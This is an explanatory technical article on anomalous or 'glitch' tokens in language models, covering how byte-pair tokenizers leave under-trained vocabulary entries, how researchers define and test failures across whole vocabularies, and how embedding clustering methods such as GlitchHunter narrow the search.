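# Finding anomalous tokens in language models with gradients, projection and clustering

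## Tokens, embeddings and why some tokens break a model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Before the model receives the text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-3 models use the same one.

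A language model can repeat nearly any token in its vocabulary when a user asks it to. An anomalous token, or glitch token, is a vocabulary entry that makes a model fail a simple test of this kind, which ordinary tokens pass. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that these tokens take up space in a fixed-size vocabulary, and that a stray one in a document can disrupt an application that processes the document. Anomalous tokens also offer an easy way to see what a model does with input that its training hardly covered.

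### How text becomes tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The algorithm starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many merges as the designer has chosen. The vocabulary then holds the starting characters plus one new symbol per merge.

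Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", each ending in an end-of-word mark, written as a dot. No pair occurs more than twice, so several tie for most frequent and the algorithm picks one of them. The first merge joins "r" and the dot into "r·". The next three make "lo", then "low" from "lo" and "w", then "er·" from "e" and "r·". To tokenize "lower", which is not among the four words, the tokenizer splits it into l, o, w, e, r and the dot, applies the merges in the order it learned them, and ends with two tokens, "low" and "er·". A model that has learned something about both tokens can handle the word reasonably well even if the word never appeared in its training data.

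GPT-2's tokenizer works the same way, except that it starts from bytes and usually attaches a space to the token that follows it. This is why many quoted token names begin with a space. The tokens " low" and "low" are different entries with different numbers.

Merging adds symbols to the vocabulary and never deletes any, so some remain after longer symbols have largely or entirely replaced them. Sennrich and colleagues noticed this in their own data with "safeguar", an intermediate step in building "safeguard". Later merges turned every occurrence into the longer token, so "safeguar" stayed in the vocabulary but no longer appeared in the tokenized text. They encountered no such symbol at test time and regarded the problem as easy to fix. GPT-2 has many leftover tokens. Entry 42,089 in its vocabulary is " TheNitrome", and entry 42,090 is " TheNitromeFan", a Reddit username. *A New Class of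 Glitch Tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes " practition", which survives beside " practitioner" and " practitioners". The fragment occurs 13 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, mostly through misspellings and words broken across lines.

### From tokens to predictions

The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix E, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Token number i retrieves row eᵢ, called the token's embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. The model doesn't receive the token's letters, so the embedding contains information about spelling only if the model learned it from the training text.

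The model's layers then turn the sequence of embeddings into a final vector h. A second matrix, the unembedding U, also has one row per entry, and the score of entry i as the next token is the dot product of its row with h, zᵢ = uᵢ · h. The model converts scores into probabilities using pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). At temperature 0, a setting that switches off random choice, the program always takes the entry with the highest probability.

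GPT-2 uses the same matrix for E and U, which is called tying the embeddings. Many later models keep them separate. To repeat a token, a model has to recognise the token's row of E in the input and give its row of U the highest score at the output, and either step can fail.

### " SolidGoldMagikarp"

In February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), two researchers at SERI-MATS, an AI-safety research programme, reported that ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" and returned "distribute" instead. They had found the token while clustering GPT embeddings for a different project, because the same few odd strings kept appearing near the clusters' centres.

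ChatGPT also reliably returned " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as " reception" over many attempts. With most of the strange tokens, it stalled after the opening quotation mark. Rumbelow and Watkins then tested davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 meant for following instructions, at temperature 0 with twelve variants of the request "Please can you repeat back the string … to me?" Some completions were evasive ("I can't hear you"), some gave an unrelated word ("dog" for "DevOnline"), some spelled out letters that had nothing to do with the string, and a few were insults. The same prompt could also produce different completions on different runs, which should not happen at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal scores, so that tiny rounding errors in the computation decided between them.

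The wrong answer depends on the model as well as on the token. In early February, a user in the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably produced "distribute", while text-davinci-002 produced "disperse". OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February, but later models also have anomalous tokens. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison (2025) relayed an exploration of two models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. When asked to repeat the string " Nameeee" and nothing else, the models variously interpreted it as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

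### A vocabulary built from other text

*SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a later post in the same series, traces many of these strings to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks and a few more are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one post at a time. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the forum's most prolific member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts. Other tokens came from the back ends of online shops ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline") and from the files of computer games.

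These strings are frequent in a few places and almost absent elsewhere, and byte-pair encoding counts occurrences regardless of how many documents contain them. One of GPT-2's tokens is a run of 64 garbled characters, alternating "Ã" and "Â". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* found 9,468 copies of it in OpenWebText, all from archive.org.

The leading explanation is that the tokenizer and the model are built from different text. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, then train the model on another collection, which they may have filtered more strictly. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the forum threads and log files behind the odd tokens were in the text used to build GPT-2's vocabulary but were later left out of the training text. The tokens stayed in the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in training, so they are called under-trained tokens.

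Land and Bartolo, of the AI company Cohere, offer the best evidence for this, because several of the models they compared share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. They took the 2% of each vocabulary whose embeddings looked least trained and put each token into repetitive prompts that make a normal token a very likely output. They counted a token as confirmed as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt.

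| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own, built from the model's training text | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 / 993 |

GPT-J and Phi-2, two independent models that use GPT-2's tokenizer, have more faulty tokens than GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in both, but not in GPT-2. The contrast is sharper in the last two rows of the table, where GPT-NeoX has very few confirmed tokens and OLMo, which uses the same vocabulary but was trained on different data, has nearly eighteen times as many.

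The mismatch does not account for everything. GPT-NeoX still has its ten, including "FFIRMED" and " affidav", which look like leftovers from tokenizer merges, like "safeguar". The counts also vary between models with the same maker and vocabulary. In Google's Gemma family, Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 of 5,117 candidates in the 2B model and 800 in the 7B model, so the test results depend on the model as well as its training text. A few anomalous tokens are also common. *Glitch Token Catalog* lists the GPT-2 token ".[" as a glitch token, although by its count the token occurs in 20,604 of OpenWebText's 20,610 files. The lists of under-trained and anomalous tokens therefore overlap but are not the same, since "under-trained" describes a cause and "anomalous" a behaviour.

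### What training does to a token it never meets

Gradients help explain why a token's absence from the training text does damage. A gradient is a vector that gives how fast a score changes when each number it depends on changes slightly. In training, the score is the model's prediction error, and each step moves every number in the model slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

If a token does not occur in a passage, its row in E is not used in the computation, so the gradient for that row is zero. If the token never occurs in training, its row keeps its random initial values unless the developers apply weight decay. Weight decay steadily shrinks the model's weights, so the row drifts towards zero.

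On the output side, training changes even the rows of tokens that never come next. Let yᵢ be 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. With the usual error measure, minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token, the gradient for row uᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h. For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every training step subtracts a small multiple of h from its row. Over many steps, this greatly lowers the token's score and leaves the rows of all such tokens pointing in a similar direction, which Land and Bartolo use to find them.

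In a model with separate input and output matrices, an under-trained token has an input embedding close to noise and almost no chance of being output. With tied embeddings, a single row serves as both input and output, and only the training signal from the output side shapes it. This difference may affect how well models repeat such tokens. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* found that all three GPT models it tested were noticeably worse at repeating anomalous strings than ordinary ones, but the drop was considerably smaller for GPT-2 XL than for the much larger GPT-J. One suggested reason is that GPT-J has separate matrices.

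### Gradients and the gaps between tokens

A gradient can also guide a search for inputs that raise a score f, such as the probability that the model fails to repeat a string. The model stays fixed, and g is the gradient of f with respect to an input embedding e. For a small change δ, f(e + δ) ≈ f(e) + g · δ, so a small step along g raises the score about as much as any step of that length can. Researchers have long done this with images, where making a pixel slightly brighter still gives an image.

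Tokens cannot be adjusted in small steps. Token 43,453 in GPT-2 is " SolidGoldMagikarp", and no token lies between it and 43,454, which need not resemble it because the numbering follows the order of merges. Embeddings lie in a continuous space, but only 50,257 points in GPT-2's embedding space belong to tokens. A gradient step almost certainly ends at some other point. The model can still compute an output for that vector, but a search that stopped there would have found a fault in an input that no user could type.

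Projection deals with this by replacing the point with the closest token embedding. However, the estimate above holds only for small changes, so it may fail if the closest token is far away. Rumbelow and Watkins faced the same difficulty in their original project, which used gradients to construct prompts, and kept their vectors close to real tokens during the search.

### Two things to search for

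Gradients, embeddings and projection serve two different goals, and it is easy to take a result for one as a result for the other.

One goal is to find faulty vocabulary entries. The fault should belong to the entry itself, so it should appear in many different prompts, and it usually has a cause in the tokenizer or the training text. The search space is also small. Anyone with access to GPT-2 can test all 50,257 entries one by one, so a cleverer method is worth using only if it saves time.

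The other goal is to find inputs whose tokens each work normally alone but together make a model err, such as a few words that cause a classifier to label a glowing film review as negative. Testing every combination is impractical, because three free positions already allow about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ of them. One reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's post looked for such an input to GPT-2 using a paragraph about COVID. After a few substitutions, including the ordinary tokens "Majesty" and "74", the model gave " 74" a probability above 99.5% as the next token.

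The same reader set " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the target output. The search succeeded by changing a tenth of the tokens, mostly by inserting " SolidGoldMagikarp" wherever it could. It never succeeded when the reader penalised that repetition. GPT-2 can evidently produce the token when the prompt is full of it, which fits the token's absence from the confirmed list for that model. A search for combinations can also run into a peculiar vocabulary entry, so a strange token in a search result needs its own test before anyone calls it faulty.

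Both goals first require defining failure, since "cannot repeat the string" and "gives it less than 1% probability" pick out different tokens. The next step is to narrow the candidates using a measure that takes little compute, such as the position or length of their embeddings, and then search among them, with or without gradients. The search only predicts which tokens will fail, so each candidate has to be tested on the actual model with prompts that weren't used to find it. Explaining the failures comes last and often requires the original data. The makers of StarCoder2, an open model for programming code, published the text used to build their tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace several of its under-trained tokens to a single document that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be.

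## Defining a failure and testing the whole vocabulary

Two research groups tested the vocabulary of Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model from Meta, by asking the model once to repeat each token. One group counted 4,743 anomalous tokens and the other 6,425. Because they tested the same model, the difference must come from which vocabulary entries they included, how they worded the request or how they scored the answers.

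### Entries to remove first

Some vocabulary entries would fail a repetition test for reasons unrelated to how well the model learned them, so some groups remove three kinds of entries before testing.

Special tokens are control markers that developers add by hand, such as the marker that opens a text. A model may receive these tokens only as input and so never learn to output them. Land and Bartolo found this in AI21's Jamba v0.1 model. Its start-of-text token had clearly occurred in training, but the token's output probability never exceeded about 10⁻⁸, so a repetition test would wrongly flag it as faulty.

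Undecodable tokens hold only part of a character. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores many characters as two to four bytes, and some tokens contain only one or two of those bytes. A prompt cannot include such a token as text.

Unreachable tokens are vocabulary entries that the tokenizer never produces from any text. For example, Llama 2's vocabulary has an entry for every possible byte, including the byte for the letter A, but the letter also has an ordinary token, which the tokenizer uses instead.

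Land and Bartolo find unreachable tokens by decoding each entry and encoding it again. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) use the same check in the preprint of *GlitchMiner*, a program that searches for anomalous tokens:

1. Decode entry number i into a string. If this fails, the entry is undecodable.
2. Put a fixed character, «, in front of the string and tokenize the result.
3. Drop the part that belongs to « and compare the rest with i. If it is anything other than the single number i, the entry is unreachable.
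4. Mark the entry as special if its string consists of letters inside angle or square brackets.

The prefix is there because some tokenizers, including Llama 2's, add a space to the start of any text. Without the prefix, the check might not distinguish a token from the version of it that begins with a space.

Fan, Li and Li (2026) applied this filter to Llama-2-7B-chat in *GlitchCleaner*, a paper on repairing anomalous tokens. The filter removed 229 of the 32,000 entries (3 special, 2 undecodable and 224 unreachable) and left 31,771 to test. Redundant byte entries probably make up much of the 224 unreachable ones.

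The removed entries should be examined separately, because they often point to mistakes in the tokenizer. In Cohere's Command R models, Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that the tokenizer could not produce from any text and that the models had clearly never learned. Which entries are removed can also depend on the version of the tokenizer software. In OLMo's tokenizer, more than 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks are unreachable, yet many of them seem to have occurred in training. Land and Bartolo traced part of this discrepancy to a change between software versions. The filter should therefore use the same tokenizer version as the model's users.

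### Repetition, spelling and length

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to do three things with each token: repeat the string, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and state its length in characters. For "Hello", the right answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. Each prompt began with three solved examples and ended with the opening words of an answer, which makes the model more likely to complete the task than to comment on it. They set the temperature to 0 and ran every test five times.

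To repeat a token, a model has to recognise it and give the same token (or its pieces) a high score at the output, but it doesn't need information about the token's letters. Spelling requires that information, and the length task also requires counting the letters.

Some tokens fail in several ways. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat "ennettuna", it returned "abcabcabcabc". It also gave the token's length as 2 instead of 9. It spelled another token, "ispiele", as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e".

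Li and colleagues combine the results into a score. Let r, s and l be 1 if the model passes the repetition, spelling and length tests, respectively, and 0 if it fails. The score is C = −(r + s + l), and a token counts as anomalous if C ≥ −2, meaning that the model failed at least one test.

Some of those wrong answers are weak evidence that the token is anomalous. GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated "romatic" as "romantic", apparently correcting a typo. GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word. Li and colleagues list this refusal among the symptoms of anomalous tokens, although their definition excludes cases where a model objects on safety grounds.

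### Failing every prompt

In the published version of *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that one prompt is too fragile a test, because a small change in wording can change the result. They use only the repetition task, but in m different templates, and measure how often a token t fails:

fail(t) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[argmaxᵥ P(v | hᵢ(t)) ≠ t]

Here hᵢ(t) is template i with token t filled in, and P(v | hᵢ(t)) is the probability that the model assigns to entry v as the next token. The bracket is 1 if the most probable entry, given by the argmax, differs from t and 0 if it matches. The sum runs over all m templates. A token counts as anomalous only if fail(t) = 1. Wu and colleagues use m = 3, so a token that fails only two templates has fail(t) = 2/3 and counts as normal.

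GlitchMiner's main template contains a request to repeat the string and the start of a reply that stops exactly where the token should come, so the model needs to make only one prediction per template. The other two templates are adapted from those used by Land and Bartolo and by Li and colleagues. The main template also guides GlitchMiner's search, so only the other two are independent of how the program found the candidate.

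The formula is lenient about prompts, but it counts a failure whenever the model's most probable first token is a fragment of the string, even if the model would have gone on to write the whole string correctly in smaller pieces. Land and Bartolo report that models commonly output the equivalent token without its leading space, which the formula also counts as a failure. Varying the templates catches some of these cases.

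Flagging tokens that fail any of three prompts produces many more false alarms than flagging only those that fail all three. Suppose a normal token has a 5% chance of failing each prompt by accident, independently of the others. It fails at least one with probability 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%, and all three with probability 0.05³ = 0.0125%. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the first rule would produce about 18,300 false alarms and the second about 16. The true gap is smaller because real failures are not independent. A string with an unusual character, for example, may cause trouble in every prompt.

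Strict tests also have a drawback. Land and Bartolo require a probability below 1% in every prompt, and they acknowledge that their test rejects some tokens that can still cause wrong behaviour.

### One model, several counts

The table compares four tests of Llama-2-7B-chat. The 6,425 comes from Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, who did not filter the vocabulary.

| Test by | A token counts if it fails | Tokens tested | Anomalous |
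|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | one repetition prompt | 32,000 | 6,425 (20.1%) |
| Fan and colleagues | one repetition prompt, with the answer already begun | 31,771 | 4,743 (14.9%) |
| Li and colleagues | any of repetition, spelling and length | 32,000 | about 2,300 (inferred) |
| Wu and colleagues | all three repetition templates | 2,000 candidates | 532 |

The first two counts differ by 1,682, and the filter can account for at most 229 of that. The rest presumably comes from differences in wording and scoring. Zhang and colleagues asked for "the token" and let the model reply freely, while Fan and colleagues asked for "the string" and supplied the first words of the answer.

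The third figure, about 2,300, is inferred from Li and colleagues' report that their search method found 1,494 anomalous tokens on average, or 65.03% of the total. Their figures are not quite consistent, because a random half of the vocabulary should contain half of the anomalous tokens, but their table gives 39%. Still, the total is well below both single-prompt counts, even though failing one of three tasks is enough for a token to count as anomalous. The solved examples in the prompts are a likely reason, since they show the model what to do with a strange string.

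The count of 532 is a lower bound because Wu and colleagues tested only the 2,000 candidates that their search ranked highest. Land and Bartolo used an even stricter test and confirmed 20 of 639 candidates in Llama 2 7B, a model from the same family.

More recent counts are far larger. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on repairing anomalous tokens by changing how the input is split, labels 22,026 of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256 tokens as anomalous (17.17%), and 29,451 of 248,320 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B (11.86%). It counts a token as anomalous if the model fails any of the repetition, spelling and length tasks, which come from GlitchQuiz, a test set that the same group introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). No tokens were removed before testing, so the totals can include control markers and fragments of characters. Under the all-templates rule, Wu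 and colleagues had confirmed 1,164 anomalous tokens in Llama-3.1-8B after 2,000 candidates. Their count is also a lower bound, but the two figures for this model are far apart, and neither means much unless the test used is reported with it.

### Tokens that fail only the length test

The length task is the most doubtful of the three because language models often miscount letters in ordinary words. Li and colleagues list "Bitmap" as a failure for Llama-2-7B-chat because the model answered 7 instead of 6. Leading spaces add to the doubt, since 7 is the right answer for a token such as " Bitmap" if the space counts as a character.

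Tang and colleagues checked how much depends on this task by counting again under narrower definitions.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three | Share failing only length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 16,579 | 22,026 | 24.73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 | 13,488 | 15,878 | 15.05% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 | 35,152 | 48,287 | 27.20% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 | 29,560 | 36,045 | 17.99% |
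| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 23,706 | 29,451 | 19.51% |
| Mistral-7B | 3,058 | 4,400 | 6,240 | 29.49% |

Across all ten models, 265,098 tokens fail at least one task, but only 146,079 fail repetition. The models can therefore repeat about 45% of the tokens that the broad definition labels anomalous. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the spelling and length tasks lowers the share of tokens labeled anomalous from 17.17% to 9.1%.

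Tang and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the length task. First, the four repair methods they compare rank in the same order under every definition of failure, which supports their conclusion about repairs but doesn't settle whether the tokens are faulty. Second, they point out that at least 80–88% of each vocabulary passes the task, which suggests that failures belong to particular tokens and not just to a general weakness in counting. This rules out a model that cannot count at all, but a model that counts short strings well and long ones badly could still pass at that rate, because most tokens are short.

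The same data give some reason to suspect that poor counting causes some of the length-only failures. Llama-3.1-8B and 70B share a vocabulary, and the larger model has 14% fewer repetition failures but 56% fewer tokens that fail only on length (2,390 against 5,447). In Google's Gemma 4 family, the larger model has 7% fewer repetition failures and 51% fewer length-only failures. If badly learned tokens caused both kinds of failure, the two rates would probably fall by more similar amounts. The larger models may simply be better at counting, although they may also have learned more about the spelling of rare tokens.

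A direct check would compare failure rates for ordinary and suspect tokens of the same length. The size of the error may also help, since being one character off on "Bitmap" is a different kind of mistake from DeepSeek-V3's answer that the nine-letter "Kapunoang" has 3 characters. Until someone makes this comparison, failing only the length task is weak evidence that a token is faulty.

### Signs of a bad test

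The clearest sign of a problem with the test is a result that changes with the prompt's wording. If a token fails when the prompt says "token" but passes when it says "string", it may still be peculiar, but the one failure does not show that the token is at fault. Running a few hundred common words through the same prompts shows roughly how often normal tokens fail. If many do, the prompt or the scoring needs work before the whole vocabulary is scanned.

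Sampling noise can also produce false results. At ordinary temperatures the program picks each token partly at random, so a normal token can fail by chance. All the groups in the Llama-2 table that generated full answers set the temperature to 0, and Tang and colleagues always took the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins found that results can vary between runs even at temperature 0, perhaps because two continuations have almost equal scores. Recording the probability of the right token, as well as whether it came first, reveals these near-ties. Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold is also much less sensitive to them, because a token that nearly comes first usually has a probability far above 1%.

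Sometimes the prompt does not contain the token being tested, because the tokenizer splits the finished prompt, and a neighbouring space or punctuation mark can change how the string is split. In Li and colleagues' example, text-davinci-003 gave a sensible answer to a question about the game studio Nitrome when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". After they deleted the space before the name, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model's answer was about curry dishes. The tokenizer behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has many entries that start with punctuation, such as "$PostalCodesNL", and Land and Bartolo note that putting a space in front of these changes the split. To catch this, a tester can tokenize each finished prompt and check that the entry's number appears in the result.

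Scoring can go wrong even when the prompt is sound. An exact comparison may reject a correct answer because of an added quotation mark or a missing leading space. Land and Bartolo also describe models so strongly biased toward English that they consistently translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. Reading a sample of the failures will usually reveal these cases.

### What a full scan costs

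A full scan queries the model once for each combination of token and prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens, so three prompts require 384,768 short queries. At an assumed 100 queries per second, the scan takes about 64 minutes.

The speed is uncertain. Li and colleagues took 331 minutes and 39 seconds to go through Llama-2-7B-chat's 32,000 tokens, or about 1.6 tokens per second. If each query took as long as one of their tokens, scanning Llama-3.1-8B would take more than 66 hours. The higher speed requires a program that processes many prompts together, and it is easier to reach with a test like Wu and colleagues', in which the model predicts only one token. Spelling takes longer because the model has to write out every letter.

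The all-templates rule saves further queries, because a token that passes the first prompt needs no more testing. If Fan and colleagues' prompt came first, only 4,743 of Llama-2-7B-chat's 31,771 tokens would go on to the second, and the whole scan would take at most 41,257 queries instead of 95,313. The any-failure rule saves much less, since most tokens pass and have to go through all three prompts.

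Full scans are practical on current models. Tang and colleagues scanned the full vocabularies of ten models, 1.84 million entries in total, with about 5.5 million queries. When a model's weights are open, a full scan is therefore the baseline that any search for single tokens must beat. This is especially true for gradient methods, because anyone who has the weights needed to compute a gradient can also run the scan.

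A search is more useful when queries take a lot of compute or money, as with a very large model or a paid service with private weights. For closed models, Land and Bartolo first tried candidates from open models with the same tokenizer. All of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these candidates.

They also ran a full scan on OLMo v1.7 to see what their shortcut had missed. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed the strict test. The shortcut, which ranked tokens by their embeddings without using gradients and tested only the top 2% (993 tokens), found 175 of the 191 failures (92%).

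## Using clusters of embeddings to choose where to look

Land and Bartolo's shortcut could skip 98% of OLMo's vocabulary because under-trained tokens tend to have unusual embeddings. Anyone with a model's weights can look for these embeddings without running the model. Rumbelow and Watkins found them by accident.

### Odd tokens near the centre

Rumbelow and Watkins wanted to know whether tokens with related meanings have nearby embeddings in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used k-means, an algorithm that splits a set of vectors into k groups:

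1. Pick k starting points, called centroids, such as k random embeddings.
2. Assign each embedding to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 never increase the total squared distance between the embeddings and their centroids, so the groups eventually stop changing. Different starting points can lead to different groups, but many of the groups that Rumbelow and Watkins found had a recognisable theme and reappeared when they restarted the algorithm.

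To see what each cluster was about, the researchers looked up the token nearest its centroid. They kept getting the same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", along with control characters. These tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centroid they were nearest.

A rough calculation shows how an odd token can be closer to a group's centroid than the group's typical members are. In GPT-2 small, the average distance between an embedding and the centroid of the whole vocabulary is 3.39. Suppose that a group's centroid lies 2 units from the overall one. In 768 dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so a typical member of the group is about √(3.39² − 2²) ≈ 2.74 from the group's centroid. An odd token that lies only 1.53 from the overall centroid is about √(2² + 1.53²) ≈ 2.52 from the group's centroid. The same holds for other groups at that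 distance. K-means still assigns the odd token elsewhere if another centroid is closer, and Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the odd tokens tended to form a few groups of their own.

The same geometry explains why, as *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports, the tokens nearest to almost any token include many anomalous ones. A reader identified this as hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional data where a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

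Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that the odd tokens had the shortest embeddings. They then guessed that the tokens lay closest to the centroid of all the embeddings. The table gives distances from that centroid. Entry 125 stands for a byte that never occurs in valid UTF-8, so ordinary training text cannot contain it.

| Model | Nearest token | Entry 125 | Average over all tokens | Farthest token |
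|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.531 (" externalToEVA") | 1.535 | 3.391 | 5.569 ("SPONSORED") |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.099 ("'re") | 3.327 | 1.838 | 3.340 ("rawdownload") |
| GPT-J | 0.062 (" attRot") | 0.063 | 1.003 | 1.309 (a garbled character) |

The guess that odd tokens lie near the centroid was right for GPT-2 small and GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, common tokens such as " It" and " That" are near the centroid and the odd ones are farthest from it. Even in GPT-2 small, the farthest tokens include web-shop strings such as "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", so a search near the centroid would miss some odd tokens.

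The position of the tokens may also be related to how badly models fail to repeat them. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* gave each model three solved examples and asked it to repeat 85 anomalous tokens. GPT-2 small and GPT-J, which have anomalous tokens near the centroid, repeated 18 and 17, while GPT-2 XL repeated 43. This counts against the idea that GPT-J does badly because it has separate input and output matrices, since GPT-2 small has a shared matrix and did about as badly. But three models are too few to show that closeness to the centroid causes the failures. GPT-2 small is also weaker in general, and repeated only 82 of 100 ordinary words, against 98 for GPT-2 XL.

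### The shared-matrix objection

A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post objected that the clusters might be an artefact of GPT-2's design. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, the embedding of a token that never occurs in training ends up as whatever vector best prevents the model from predicting that token. The commenter believed that GPT-3 had separate matrices and expected its embeddings to look quite different. OpenAI has not released those embeddings, so outsiders cannot check.

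McCormick (2025) provides independent evidence that training leaves this mark on GPT-2. Drawing on a notebook by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, he notes that GPT-2 has a built-in bias for or against predicting each token, whatever the prompt. The bias is most positive for words like "the" and most negative for many word fragments and very rare tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". When McCormick looked for the vocabulary entries closest to various vectors inside GPT-2, he often found tokens with a strong bias in either direction, which he filtered out.

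GPT-J is a good test of the objection because it uses GPT-2's tokenizer but has separate input and output embedding matrices. Its anomalous tokens still lie close together, so these clusters don't require a shared matrix. The 19 tokens nearest the centroid, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", "EStreamFrame" and "StreamerBot", are all between 0.061 and 0.064 from it, while the average distance is 1.003.

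The cause must be different in GPT-J, since output training does not change its input rows. The nearly equal distances would make sense if these rows had kept small starting values or if weight decay had shrunk them towards zero. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* also suggests that different starting values could explain why the tokens lie in different places in different models.

The objection is still a good reason not to assume that a rule such as "look near the centroid" will transfer from one model to another. Both GPT-2 models use a single matrix for input and output embeddings, yet the rule works in only one of them. In all three models, many badly trained tokens have embeddings close to each other, wherever in the space they lie.

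### How GlitchHunter searches

Li and colleagues based a search program, GlitchHunter, on this idea. It looks for dense groups of tokens anywhere in the embedding space and queries the model about a few tokens from each group.

The program first builds a token embedding graph, in which every token is a point with links to its k = 50 nearest neighbours. Two tokens have a link if either is among the other's 50 nearest. The weight of a link from token i to token j is

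w(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d(i, j) is the distance between their embeddings and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. That neighbour gets a weight of 1, and the weights fall off for tokens farther away. The program sets σᵢ so that the weights from i to its neighbours add up to log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64. A token in an empty region gets a larger σᵢ than one in a crowded region, which makes the weights comparable across the space.

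GlitchHunter then divides the graph with the Leiden algorithm, which finds groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Leiden starts with every token in its own group. It moves tokens between groups when this improves the division, splits groups whose members are poorly connected, treats each resulting group as a single point and repeats. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of groups in advance. A setting called the resolution, which Li and colleagues fix at 75, controls how finely it divides the graph. They preferred Leiden partly because the results of k-means depend on its starting points.

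The whole search runs in rounds:

1. Build the graph from all remaining tokens and divide it into clusters.
2. Draw a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster and test them on the model at temperature 0.
3. Keep the whole cluster if the share of failures is above a threshold r, and otherwise discard it.
4. If this round discarded any tokens, start again with the rest. If not, stop and output everything that is left.

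Li and colleagues set r = 0, so a single failure saves a cluster. (Their pseudocode keeps a cluster if the share is at least r, which would keep every cluster when r = 0. Their text requires the share to exceed r, and the method only makes sense that way.)

Sampling reduces the number of queries but causes the program to miss some anomalous tokens. If the program draws 5 tokens from a cluster of 100 that contains 10 anomalous ones, there is about a 58% chance that all 5 are normal, in which case it permanently discards all 10 anomalous tokens. With 50 anomalous tokens in the cluster, the chance drops to about 3%. GlitchHunter is therefore good at finding anomalous tokens grouped with many others, but poor at finding isolated ones. A cluster is also sampled again in every round, and each draw must include an anomalous token for the cluster to be kept.

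### GlitchHunter's results

Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open models and compared its output with their own scan of each vocabulary. They report precision, the share of proposed tokens that are anomalous, and recall, the share of all anomalous tokens that the method finds. One baseline uses k-means with k = 50 and proposes every token in the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space. Another proposes a random half of the vocabulary, so its precision roughly equals the share of all tokens that are anomalous.

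| Model | Random half: precision | Central k-means group: precision / recall | GlitchHunter: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54% | 21.54% / 41.03% | 100% / 58.91% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54% | 24.25% / 40.86% | 100% / 63.15% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5.61% | 27.40% / 21.89% | 100% / 65.03% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 5.38% | 32.88% / 13.67% | 100% / 65.48% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.74% | 20.91% / 9.64% | 100% / 44.68% |
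| ChatGLM2-6B | 6.43% | 16.08% / 41.91% | 95.51% / 69.45% |
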